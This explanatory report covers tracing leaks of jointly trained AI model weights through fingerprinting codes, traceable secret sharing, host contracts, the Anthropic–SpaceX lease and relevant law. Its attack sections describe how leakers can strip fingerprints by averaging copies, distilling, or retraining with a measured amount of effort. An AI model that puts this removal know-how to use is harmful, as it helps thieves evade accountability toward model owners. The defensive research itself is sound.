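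*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024) proposes marking both a model's weights and its answers to trigger queries. The queries would identify one guilty recipient, which could justify a legal demand for the weights, and the marks in the weights would then identify any accomplices. The researchers tested this with 100 recipients and a small model that reads handwritten digits. The marks in the weights worked well, but the trigger answers largely stopped identifying anyone until the researchers changed the training method.

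In federated learning, several parties train one model together without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy locally and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. *FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022), an early tracing system for this setting, had the server put a different mark in each participant's copy. It assumed an honest server and did not use a code designed to resist participants who combine their copies.

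### What averaging does to a fingerprint

Two recipients can combine their copies by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. Suppose the issuer has marked six weights in the joint model, and A and C average their copies:

| Marked weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's copy | Up | Up | Down | Down | Up | Down |
| B's copy | Up | Down | Down | Up | Up | Up |
| C's copy | Down | Up | Down | Up | Down | Down |
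| Average of A and C | Cancelled | Up | Down | Cancelled | Cancelled | Down |

Three marks cancel out. The other three match both A's and C's marks, while B's marks match only at weight 3. But with so few marks, an innocent party has a one-in-eight chance of matching all three.

Averaging copies of the model also needs no training data, takes little computing power and doesn't make the model worse, as Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) point out in *BlackCATT*. In their test with 20 recipients, averaging two copies kept the model accurate but ruined most of the trigger answers. One cheat could do this alone by joining the group under two names.

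The more parties collude, the fewer marks their copies have in common. If each mark is up or down with equal probability, three colluders' copies match on about a quarter of the marks, and ten colluders' copies match on only about one in 512. The colluders can set the rest however they like, so the issuer needs a pattern of marks, called a code, that still identifies them.

### Tardos codes

A leaked model or key cannot be traced to the leaker with certainty by a code whose marks each have only two possible values. According to *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010), Boneh and Shaw showed that such a code must sometimes lead to errors if it involves no randomness. The issuer therefore has to choose marks at random and accept a small chance of accusing an innocent party.

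Gábor Tardos published the standard solution in 2003. For each marked weight, the issuer secretly picks a probability of "up", usually close to 0% or 100%, and uses it to draw each recipient's mark at random. When a copy leaks, the tracer compares its marks with each recipient's and gives more points for less likely matches.

Suppose only 10% of copies should have "up" at a certain weight, and the leaked copy has "up" there. Every recipient with "up" gains 3 points, and every recipient with "down" loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's expected score is zero, because 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0, so innocent scores stay fairly close to zero over thousands of marks. The colluders' scores rise because they can't find the marks they all share, so those marks remain in the leaked copy. Where their copies differ, they can choose either value, but they can only guess which one is rare.

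The number of marks has to grow with the square of the number of colluders, as a rough calculation shows. With m marks, the colluders' combined score is proportional to m, so each of c colluders scores about m/c. An innocent party's score varies by chance, typically by about √m. For m/c to stand out clearly from √m, m has to be several times c². *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Skoric and Oosterwijk, 2012) calls this length asymptotically optimal, meaning that for large groups no code's length can grow more slowly than c².

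Tardos's original formula, as given by Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, is:

**m = 100 × c² × ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉**

Here ε is the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient, and the brackets mean rounding up. If ε is one in a million, the logarithm is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, which rounds up to 14. For three colluders, the formula then gives 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 marks.

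However, Tardos proved the formula only for codes designed to resist at least seven colluders. A code that resists seven also resists three, so partners who want to rely on the original proof need the longer one:

| Colluders | Marks needed | Covered by the original proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,600 | No |
| 3 | 12,600 | No |
| 7 | 68,600 | Yes |
| 10 | 140,000 | Yes |

The formula also leaves a wide safety margin. With 12,600 marks, an innocent recipient's score typically varies by at most about 112 points, but under the original rule the issuer accuses only recipients who score above 840, which is 7.5 times the typical variation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold of about 4.8 times the variation would be enough to limit the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient to one in a million. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) proves that a code less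 than a quarter as long can give the same protection, partly by also awarding points where the leaked mark is "down". For three colluders, that would be roughly 3,000 marks. Škorić and colleagues estimate that a fifth of the original length may suffice when the issuer can tolerate missing a guilty group fairly often.

Codes of these lengths are hard to fit in films, which Tardos codes were largely meant to protect. A typical system can read about seven marks per minute of video, so 12,600 marks would take 30 hours of film. A model with a trillion weights has far more room for marks.

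Adding more copies requires few extra marks. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011) gives the number of marks needed as 100 × c² × ln(n/ε), where c is the number of colluders, n is the number of recipients and ε is the chance of accusing any innocent one. For three colluders and a one-in-a-million chance, four copies require about 13,700 marks and 100 copies about 16,600, or 21% more. A, B and C could therefore have a separately marked copy for each place where the model is stored, including H's machines. The marks would then distinguish a leak from C's own office from a leak of the copy that C keeps at H.

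### Two experiments in 2026

BlackCATT and a system called ZK-Trace both apply Tardos codes to jointly trained models, but they read the marks differently. BlackCATT can read them just by querying the model. In BlackCATT, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues gave each recipient's copy its own answers to the same 250 trigger images, so one set of queries tests every recipient at once. While marking the copies, the server averages pairs of them and trains the copies so that each average still gives one of the two recipients' answers.

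The tests used two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, mostly with 20 recipients. With the final version of each model, the queries identified at least one member of every pair of colluders. For groups of five, they identified at least one member every time with ResNet18 but only 46% of the time with VGG16. Many researchers treat a 50% chance of being caught as enough to deter colluders. That chance may deter someone sharing a film, but a rival that expects to save hundreds of millions of dollars might take the risk.

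In *ZK-Trace*, Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026) trained one ResNet-18 model to classify interference with satellite navigation signals and another to classify everyday images. The recipients were 10 or 40 simulated monitoring stations. One version of their method spreads 512 marks over 4,800 scaling values in the model and is meant to resist two colluders. The other puts 2,048 marks in the model's internal responses to chosen inputs and is meant to resist three. Both require access to the model's internals, not just its final answers.

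When one recipient leaked its copy, the marks in the weights identified that recipient in all 1,000 trials. In a stricter test, the tracer could accuse someone only if a separate calculation confirmed that the risk of a false accusation was at most one in 1,000 per investigation. The tracer identified all 160 single leakers and at least one member of 712 of the 720 pairs of leakers, without naming anyone innocent.

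The success rates in this table are for averaged copies. In the ZK-Trace rows, two figures mean satellite signals and everyday images, in that order:

| System | Colluders | At least one identified |
|---|---|---|
| BlackCATT, VGG16 | 2 | 100% |
| BlackCATT, VGG16 | 5 | 46% |
| BlackCATT, ResNet18 | 2 or 5 | 100% |
| ZK-Trace, marks in weights | 2 | 100% |
| ZK-Trace, marks in weights | 3 | 95%, 75% |
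| ZK-Trace, marks in weights | 8 | 15%, 0% |
| ZK-Trace, marks in responses | 2 to 5 | 100% |
| ZK-Trace, marks in responses | 8 | 76%, 100% |

Neither system produced a false accusation at its normal setting. To measure the risk, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues loosened their rule to allow a false accusation rate of up to 10%. Tracing by queries then pointed to the wrong recipient in at most 4.2% of tests, and pointed to a recipient in 8.4% of tests on unrelated models that nobody had stolen. Karim and colleagues tested an older type of code, based on DeepMarks, on averaged copies. That code produced a false accusation in half the cases, because it is designed for a tracer who can read every mark perfectly.

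These results are encouraging for three partners, since no more than three can collude. But the models were tiny by current standards, and none generated text. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues write that a generative model would need an extra mechanism, such as a private classifier trained alongside each copy, to turn its output into a simple answer the tracer can score. Success rates may differ for a language model, so A, B and C could measure them by averaging, retraining and compressing some of their own marked copies before handing out the real ones.

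### How a leaker can remove the marks

A thief can also alter a copy before publishing it. A leaked copy may have been fine-tuned, pruned (some weights deleted) or quantised (weights stored less precisely) even if nobody was trying to hide its origin, because these are common ways to adapt a model.

Karim and colleagues tested pruning, rounding and fine-tuning on a related set of marks, which identify the parties that contributed to the shared model rather than the recipient of a copy. The marks survived all three changes. Pruning half the model cut its accuracy on satellite signals from 93% to 31%, and rounding every weight to one of four values cut it to 29%, so a thief would gain little from either copy. But after long fine-tuning, the model still had an accuracy of 82%.

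Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested BlackCATT against colluders who pruned the averaged model and then retrained it on all their data. Identification remained likely with up to three colluders on the simpler image set and up to four on the harder one.

Distillation, in which the thief trains a new model to imitate the leaked one and publishes the imitation, is a greater threat to tracing. It removed the recipient marks from the weights in all of Karim and colleagues' tests, because the new model has different weights. The marks in the internal responses survived in all 20 runs in which the new model copied the old one's internal responses, and in 19 of 20 when it also had a different design. But they disappeared in all 20 runs in which the new model copied only the final answers. Distilling a large language model takes much more computing power than averaging two copies, so the computing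 power needed would deter a careless employee more than a rival company.

A recipient can also work out roughly what its own marks are and train its copy to reverse them. If it overdoes this, its score becomes so negative that the tracer can tell it tampered. Karim and colleagues tried an attack of this kind against both versions of the marks, with different amounts of training:

| Training effort | Copies that escaped |
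|---|---|
| Same as the issuer used for marking | 5 of 20 |
| Twice as much | 20 of 20 |
| Four times as much | 0 of 20 |

The recipient can't see its score to tell when to stop, but it might estimate how much effort is needed by practising on copies it had marked itself. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved this problem.

A party may also leak an earlier, less well-marked version of a model. When two BlackCATT recipients leaked the ResNet18 model after 250 of its 1,500 training rounds, its accuracy was 68.9%, only slightly below the final 70.2%. The final set of triggers missed 72% of such pairs, while the triggers from round 250 missed only 8%, so an issuer should keep every old set. With VGG16, even the triggers from the same round as the leaked model missed 63% of pairs.

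Fingerprints can also reduce accuracy. The marked copies in ZK-Trace were about 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points less accurate than the unmarked model. Companies that spend heavily to gain a point or two over competitors would find that hard to accept. Larger models may have room for marks while losing less accuracy, but the partners would have to test that too.

### When the issuer is a suspect

Suppose A made the copies and the fingerprint points to C. C can reply that A kept C's copy and leaked it to frame C. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that if the server holds the issued copies, their system can't determine whether the server or the recipient leaked one. BlackCATT also relies on a fully trusted server.

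In ZK-Trace, the issuer, A, publishes a commitment to each recipient's marks before any dispute. The commitment is a sealed value that A can't change later, so A can't swap B's marks for C's once a leak appears. But A still knows C's marks and can put them in another copy at any time. Each recipient can also prove its identity with a secret key, though this doesn't show whether C leaked the model, because C would have the key either way.

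Karim and colleagues write that proving who was issued a copy would require signed delivery receipts and a trustworthy setup. But C's receipt would not prove that A deleted its own copy. To keep A from ever seeing C's finished copy, the partners could run the marking program inside a TEE. The program would choose the marks, encrypt C's copy with C's public key and send the list of marks to an outside auditor. This protects C only if the TEE works and the auditor does not help A.

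If the issuer leaks the unmarked original, the leaked copy has no fingerprint to trace, so the partners should also create the original inside the TEE or delete it in front of witnesses.

The quoted chance of a false accusation, such as one in a million, depends on the same secrecy. It is the chance that an innocent party's marks match by luck, assuming the leakers know nothing about those marks. If A breaks into the auditor's files and learns B's marks, A can put them in a leaked copy on purpose. A could also steal B's copy and publish it. In either case, B would score high despite being innocent, so the partners also need other evidence, such as access records showing when someone last opened B's copy.

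### Tracing a stolen share of the key

A dishonest partner can sell its share of the key instead of a copy of the model. In the earlier example, A, B and C divide the key 7 so that any two of them can recover it. Their shares are points on a line modulo 17. A has 12 at x = 1, B has 0 at x = 2, and C has 5 at x = 3.

C could sell its share to a buyer who hopes to get another share elsewhere. If C sold the numbers that make up its share, anyone who saw them would know they were C's. C could instead hide them in a program or device, often called a box, that takes any other partner's share and returns the key.

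*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) introduced a defence against such sales. The aim was to ensure that any party selling its share risks leaving evidence that would stand up in court. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) developed the idea further, for a setting where a group smaller than the threshold builds the box and the tracer can only put shares in and observe the output.

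A simplified version of the test works like this, if the tracer knows everyone's shares:

1. The tracer invents a false share, for example 0 at x = 4, and gives it to the box.
2. The box draws a line through this point and its hidden point, C's 5 at x = 3. It returns the line's value at x = 0, which is 3.
3. The tracer now knows two points on that line, 3 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 4, so it can calculate the line: 3 + 12x, modulo 17.
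4. It compares this line with each partner's share. At x = 1 the line gives 15, but A's share is 12. At x = 2 it gives 10, but B's share is 0. At x = 3 it gives 5, which is C's share.

The false share produces a line different from the true one. Two different lines can cross only once, and these cross at the seller's point. A real share would not have identified the seller, because the true line goes through all three partners' points and the box would have returned 7 whoever built it.

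C could try to defeat this simple test by making the box check the recovered key on the encrypted weights and return nothing if the key doesn't work. False shares produce wrong keys, so the tracer would learn nothing. A box may also work only some of the time, so a practical tracing method has to work despite failed queries.

Shares in the 2021 scheme grow with the square of the secret's length, so a share of a 256-bit key is on the order of 65,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. In both of the 2024 schemes, a share is only twice as long as the secret, or 64 bytes. For a single key, the difference hardly matters to companies that store terabytes of weights. The newer work is more useful because the tracer doesn't need to know anything about how the sellers built the box. One of its two schemes is also based on Shamir's widely used method.

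Here too, the tracer could be lying. If A divided the key and kept a list of the shares, A could build a box around C's share and claim to have bought it. A fair scheme therefore has to protect an honest partner even from whoever divided the key. The evidence against C must include something that only C had and that the tracer could have obtained only from C's box.

Who can run the test also matters. If tracing requires a secret list, B has to trust whoever keeps it. With public tracing, anyone can use published information to test the box and check the result. That suits partners who distrust each other, but the published information must not help anyone recover the shares or frame a partner.

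### When enough parties collude

All of this works only while the sellers have fewer shares than the threshold. If A and C both cheat under the 2-of-3 rule, they can recover the key, which is the number 7, and sell it. Any other pair would recover the same number, so no test of the key can identify the sellers, and B is under as much suspicion as A and C.

Under a 3-of-3 rule, one or two dishonest partners can sell only a box, which a tracer may be able to link to them. If all three sell the key together, no innocent partner could be wrongly accused. The 3-of-3 rule therefore makes tracing easier, but it also lets any one partner block use of the model.

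*Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) describes encryption schemes that can trace a group that reaches the threshold. If such a group builds and sells a device that decrypts messages, a tracer can query the device and identify some of the members. This is useful when new encrypted messages keep arriving, because the buyer needs a working device to read them. It is much less useful for model weights, because A and C can decrypt them once and sell the file.

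The partners could close part of this gap by combining a divided key with fingerprints. They would store three encrypted copies of the model instead of one, with a copy for each pair of partners. Each copy would have its own fingerprint and its own key, split between the two members of that pair. Any two partners could still run the model. If the copy for A and C leaked, its fingerprint would rule out B unless B had stolen that copy. A and C would both be suspects, and so would H if it had ever run their copy on a machine whose memory it could read. For a two-terabyte model, the three copies would take six terabytes of storage, which is cheap compared with the accelerators.

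## What contracts between the parties can enforce

Even if a fingerprint and a signed log show that the leaked joint model came from C's copy, C doesn't have to pay anyone unless a contract or a law requires it to. A contract can state what each party must do, let the others check that it does, set what it owes if it doesn't, and specify how much evidence counts as proof.

A contract can also make failing to provide a safeguard a breach. Suppose H promises that two people will attend every repair of A's machines, and a camera records a technician working alone. A can then claim compensation without proving that the technician copied the weights, which A probably could never prove.

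### Anthropic as SpaceX's tenant

Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus data centres although SpaceX owns the rival developer xAI. Some of the terms are public because both companies had to describe them before selling shares. SpaceX's filing of May 2026, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), gave a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX was still adding capacity. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The companies have since changed the terms, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found by comparing the two companies' filings:

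| | SpaceX's filings, May and June | Anthropic's filing, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |
| End of the term | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |

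The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing the agreements themselves. SpaceX replied that it didn't have to, partly because its business didn't substantially depend on them. It argued that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else, and that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

The public therefore knows the price and the exit terms, but the clauses on data, security, staff access and liability don't appear to have been published. Anthropic may well have negotiated strict rules on who can enter the data halls and what SpaceX owes if weights leak, but outsiders can't check this.

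SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, has also described the deal in ways that don't quite match the filings. He called it a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the compute back if it became scarce. He may have meant three months without notice plus 90 days of notice, which is about 180 days, but his words could also mean 180 days plus 90 days' notice, which is 270 days.

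Musk also claimed a right to reclaim the compute "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity", but the published terms don't include it. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic. Arbitrators would struggle to apply such a test without a definition. The claim matters only until early 2027, after which SpaceX can give notice for any reason and have the first machines back in April. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), nobody had reported a notice from either side as of 17 November.

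The two sites also need different contracts. At Colossus 1, where Anthropic is the only tenant, the contract mainly has to control SpaceX's own staff. Anthropic has also booked capacity at the larger Colossus II, according to a June correction by Willison, who had first understood that SpaceX would keep that site for itself.

SpaceX said in its May filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said Anthropic would add NVIDIA GB200 accelerators there throughout June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic therefore needs SpaceX to keep Claude's weights away from the people and machines at Colossus II that produce a competing model. The separation would have to cover the network switches, the management network and the technicians as well as the accelerators.

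Google signed a similar agreement with SpaceX in June 2026, for about 110,000 accelerators at $920 million a month. Techstrong IT reports that Google keeps all rights to its content, models and data. If SpaceX delivered too few accelerators by 30 September, Google could leave after a one-month grace period or accept fewer for a lower fee.

The clause on late delivery is easy to enforce, because Google can count the accelerators and calculate the discount. The ownership clause is harder to enforce. It would help Google win a case over a stolen model, but Google would first have to discover and prove the theft.

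### Assurances to governments

Governments sometimes also want assurances before a developer puts advanced models on foreign machines. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding set of assurances that they had developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described some of the options to Reuters that May. One was a "vault within a vault", which would keep the chips and weights in a separate part of the data centre with restricted entry. Microsoft could also seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. The companies don't appear to have published the full text of their agreement, so it is unclear how often anyone inspects the sites or who sees the access records.

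Unlike Microsoft, the US government can punish a breach by refusing export licences for the next shipment of chips. This works as long as the host wants more chips. But the government decides when to use that power, and it may overlook a breach for diplomatic reasons. Assurances from the host's own government are also worth little if A fears that government will order the host to copy the weights.

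### The clauses A, B, C and H would need

If A, B and C each sign a separate contract with H, A has no contract with B. A could sue H for failing to keep B out, but its claim against B would rest on general laws against hacking and theft. It would be better for all four to sign one agreement in which each makes its promises to all the others. The agreement would also cover the joint model, where H is not the only party that could be at fault.

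| Clause | What it could require | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Nobody runs or retrains the joint model without three signatures | A recorded run with no matching approval |
| Segregation | H gives each developer its own machines, storage and credentials | A scheduler entry that puts two tenants on one machine, or a credential on B's machines that opens A's storage |
| Key custody | Keys to A's weights stay in a service outside H | Signs that H kept a key after a job, such as weights that H decrypted without a release |
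| Access records | H and the tenant both sign each entry, and both keep it for ten years | A signed receipt for an entry that is missing from H's log |
| Audit | An auditor may arrive unannounced and choose what to inspect | The auditor's dated note that H refused entry |
| Incident notice | Each party warns the others within 24 hours of a suspected intrusion and stops deleting records | The time of the first alarm compared with the time of the warning |
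| Deletion on exit | H erases A's files and destroys any disk it can't erase | A disk serial number missing from the destruction list, or A's files on a disk that H kept |
| Liability | The party in breach pays fixed sums for missing safeguards and damages for leaks | Training bills and lost sales, which show the size of the loss |
| Dispute resolution | All four accept the same arbitrators and give them any entry they request | A refusal to reveal an entry whose hash is in the log |

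The first clause needs careful wording. Anthropic's terms for schools show how confidentiality clauses usually work. The recipient of secret information must protect it as carefully as its own secrets, and with at least "reasonable care", and is responsible for what its staff do. The duty doesn't cover information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient, or that the recipient develops independently.

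Those exceptions are sensible for ordinary business secrets but risky for weights. If B published the joint model, C could argue that the weights were no longer secret and that it could use them freely. If H trained a suspiciously similar model, it could claim to have developed that model independently. The partners should therefore state in the contract that a leak doesn't release anyone from it, ban training on the joint model's answers, and require each party to keep records of how it trained any competing model.

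The partners should keep access records for years because a leak may come to light long after the theft. If C's copy appears online in 2029 and H deletes its logs after 90 days, the partners will have no logs to match against the copy's fingerprint. Keeping the records takes little storage, since a million one-kilobyte entries take up only a gigabyte.

An auditor also needs the right to check enough log entries to have a good chance of finding false ones. Suppose H's log contains 10,000 entries, of which 20 are false. If the auditor picks 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). If the auditor picks 1,000, the chance rises to 88%. Even checking every entry wouldn't reveal copying that nobody logged, so the auditor should also be able to inspect disks, seals and camera footage.

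Contracts should require a party to give notice when it suspects it is responsible for an incident, without waiting for confirmation. OpenAI's monitoring raised its first alarm more than three weeks before the company connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. A duty to report only confirmed responsibility would have started too late to help anyone stop the attack. Reporting every alarm would send partners too many false ones, so they need to agree on examples of what must be reported.

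A can take its weights out quickly when it leaves, because a connection of 10 gigabits per second transfers two terabytes in about 27 minutes. A will need the 90 days to find other accelerators. Before it leaves, A should tell its key service to refuse all further releases to H, which makes any leftover encrypted copy useless unless H has kept the key. H can sign a statement that it has no unencrypted copy. Nobody can prove that no such copy exists, but if one turned up later, the false statement would make H's position much worse.

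### How much proof is enough

In most civil cases, the side that makes a claim has to show that it is more likely true than not. This can be hard for A if the evidence is a fingerprint from C's copy, a key release to H and three companies' denials. The partners can agree beforehand that weaker evidence has milder consequences:

| Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A missing entry or an unexplained key release | The party responsible for it must open its records to the auditor |
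| A fingerprint that matches C's copy | Until the arbitrators have ruled, C can't run the joint model but must still sign the runs that A and B agree on |
| The same fingerprint, plus an independent record that C's account opened the copy | C pays damages unless it can show that someone else took the copy |

The last rule shifts the burden of proof to C, which has the best access to its own logs and staff. The rule is harsh on C if B broke into C's systems and hid the evidence. It also gives a dishonest partner a reason to frame C. A fairer version would make C pay a fixed sum for failing to guard its copy, and full damages only if the arbitrators found that C had leaked it on purpose or ignored obvious risks.

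The partners can apply the same idea to missing records. If H can't produce its log for the night of the leak, the arbitrators could assume the missing entries would have hurt H's case. H would then have nothing to gain from deleting them. But the rule needs an exception for a fire or a failed disk that H reported at the time.

The arbitrators will need technical experts and the power to act within hours, because a leaked file spreads quickly. With private arbitration, the partners don't have to make their logs public, but H's other customers may never learn that H lost.

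### What money can't undo

Damages can't undo the copying of weights. A court can order C to delete its copy and stop selling a product based on it, but the contract doesn't bind strangers who downloaded the file, because they didn't sign it. Many of them will be anonymous or in countries where A can't easily sue.

Hosts also tend to limit what they owe. Cloud contracts often cap it at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose A pays H $4 million a month and H leaks a model that cost $200 million to train. The cap is $48 million, so A recovers at most 24% of its training costs, and nothing for lost sales. A should ask for a higher cap for leaked weights, and for no cap if H's management copied them deliberately.

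This formula is less of a problem for a large tenant. At $3.1 billion a month, a 12-month cap would be about $37 billion. No cap in Anthropic's contract is public, so this figure only illustrates the effect of size.

Who writes the contract also depends on size. A developer with fifty employees usually has to accept a big host's standard terms, including its cap and its limits on audits. Anthropic could bargain, but SpaceX still got the short term it wanted in May. By October, Anthropic was paying much more and had a longer period in which SpaceX couldn't give notice.

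Being able to leave a contract easily partly makes up for weak remedies. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancelable unless the other side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put these commitments at $111 billion, $110 billion and $31 billion. If Anthropic distrusted one of these hosts, it could move its weights elsewhere, but it would have to prove a serious breach to stop paying. It can leave its SpaceX contract from early 2027 without proving a breach.

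### Whether mutual dependence prevents breaches

Hosts can reply that they hardly need the threat of a lawsuit, because angering customers would cost them far more. SpaceX, for example, got 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). That revenue came to about $5 billion. Evercore ISI analyst Kutgun Maral calculated that Anthropic's full fee would make up 25–28% of the revenue forecast for early 2027, according to *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally* (2026).

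SpaceX had argued in June that it could easily replace Anthropic or use the machines for its own models. Using them for its own models may be harder than it claimed. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. If the report is right, SpaceX needs an outside tenant for that site more than its letter suggested, though the tenant needn't be Anthropic.

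Whether dependence deters theft comes down to how much business is left to lose and how likely the tenant is to notice. Suppose H makes a profit of $20 million a month from A, a copy of A's model is worth $200 million to H, and A has a 50% chance of detecting the theft and leaving:

| Time left on the contract | Profit at stake | Expected loss from stealing | Is stealing worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
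| 24 months | $480 million | $240 million | No |
| 3 months, after notice | $60 million | $30 million | Yes |

The danger is therefore greatest once either side has given notice, which is when H's staff prepare the machines for the next tenant. A should move its most valuable weights before it gives notice, or at least on the same day. The table leaves out the risk that H's other customers might also leave, so the deterrent is stronger than shown for a host with many tenants and a reputation to protect. At a 5% chance of detection, however, stealing would be profitable even with 24 months left. Mutual dependence deters theft better when good logs and fingerprints make detection likely.

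If A has nowhere else to run its model, its dependence on H may also discourage it from accusing H of a breach it can't prove. Anthropic reduces this problem by spreading its work over several hosts. It has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the capacity from them. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic leases the chips for this programme separately, so it could change landlords and keep the hardware.

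### What the law requires of hosts

AI laws mostly put the duty to protect weights on the developer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. If that infrastructure belongs to H, A remains responsible and has to pass the duty on by contract. California's SB 53 (2025) also requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

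Hosts in the EU have duties under more general laws:

| EU law | What the host must do | Limit for a developer like A |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive | Manage security risks, and send the authorities a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours | The duty to tell customers centres on incidents likely to disrupt the service, and silent copying may disrupt nothing |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Follow the customer's instructions, allow audits, and delete or return data at the end | It covers personal data, so it may protect prompts but usually not weights |
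| Data Act | Let cloud customers leave on no more than two months' notice, keep their data available for at least 30 days, then erase it | The customer still can't see whether the host kept a copy |

If a user's prompts contain personal data, the law gives the customer a right to audit how the host handles them. A has to negotiate the same right for its weights, even though they are worth far more to a thief.

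US law gives A more help after a theft than before it. Laws on reporting data breaches mainly protect personal information. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a developer can sue anyone who knowingly takes or uses its secrets, including someone who never signed a contract. A court can order the thief to stop and, if the theft was deliberate and malicious, award extra damages of up to twice the actual damages. But the developer must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Clauses on keys, staff access and audits would help A show that it took such measures, provided A used them.

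Export rules restrict where weights may go more than they regulate how hosts guard them. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models and set security conditions for some data centres abroad. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule and not enforce it.

The US government can still intervene in a particular case, as with the export control directive that Anthropic cited when it had two models withdrawn from Bedrock. A contract between A and H can't overrule such an order, but it can require H to tell A about any order that affects A's weights, unless the law forbids H from doing so. It can also require H to give A time to remove the weights before anyone else gets access.
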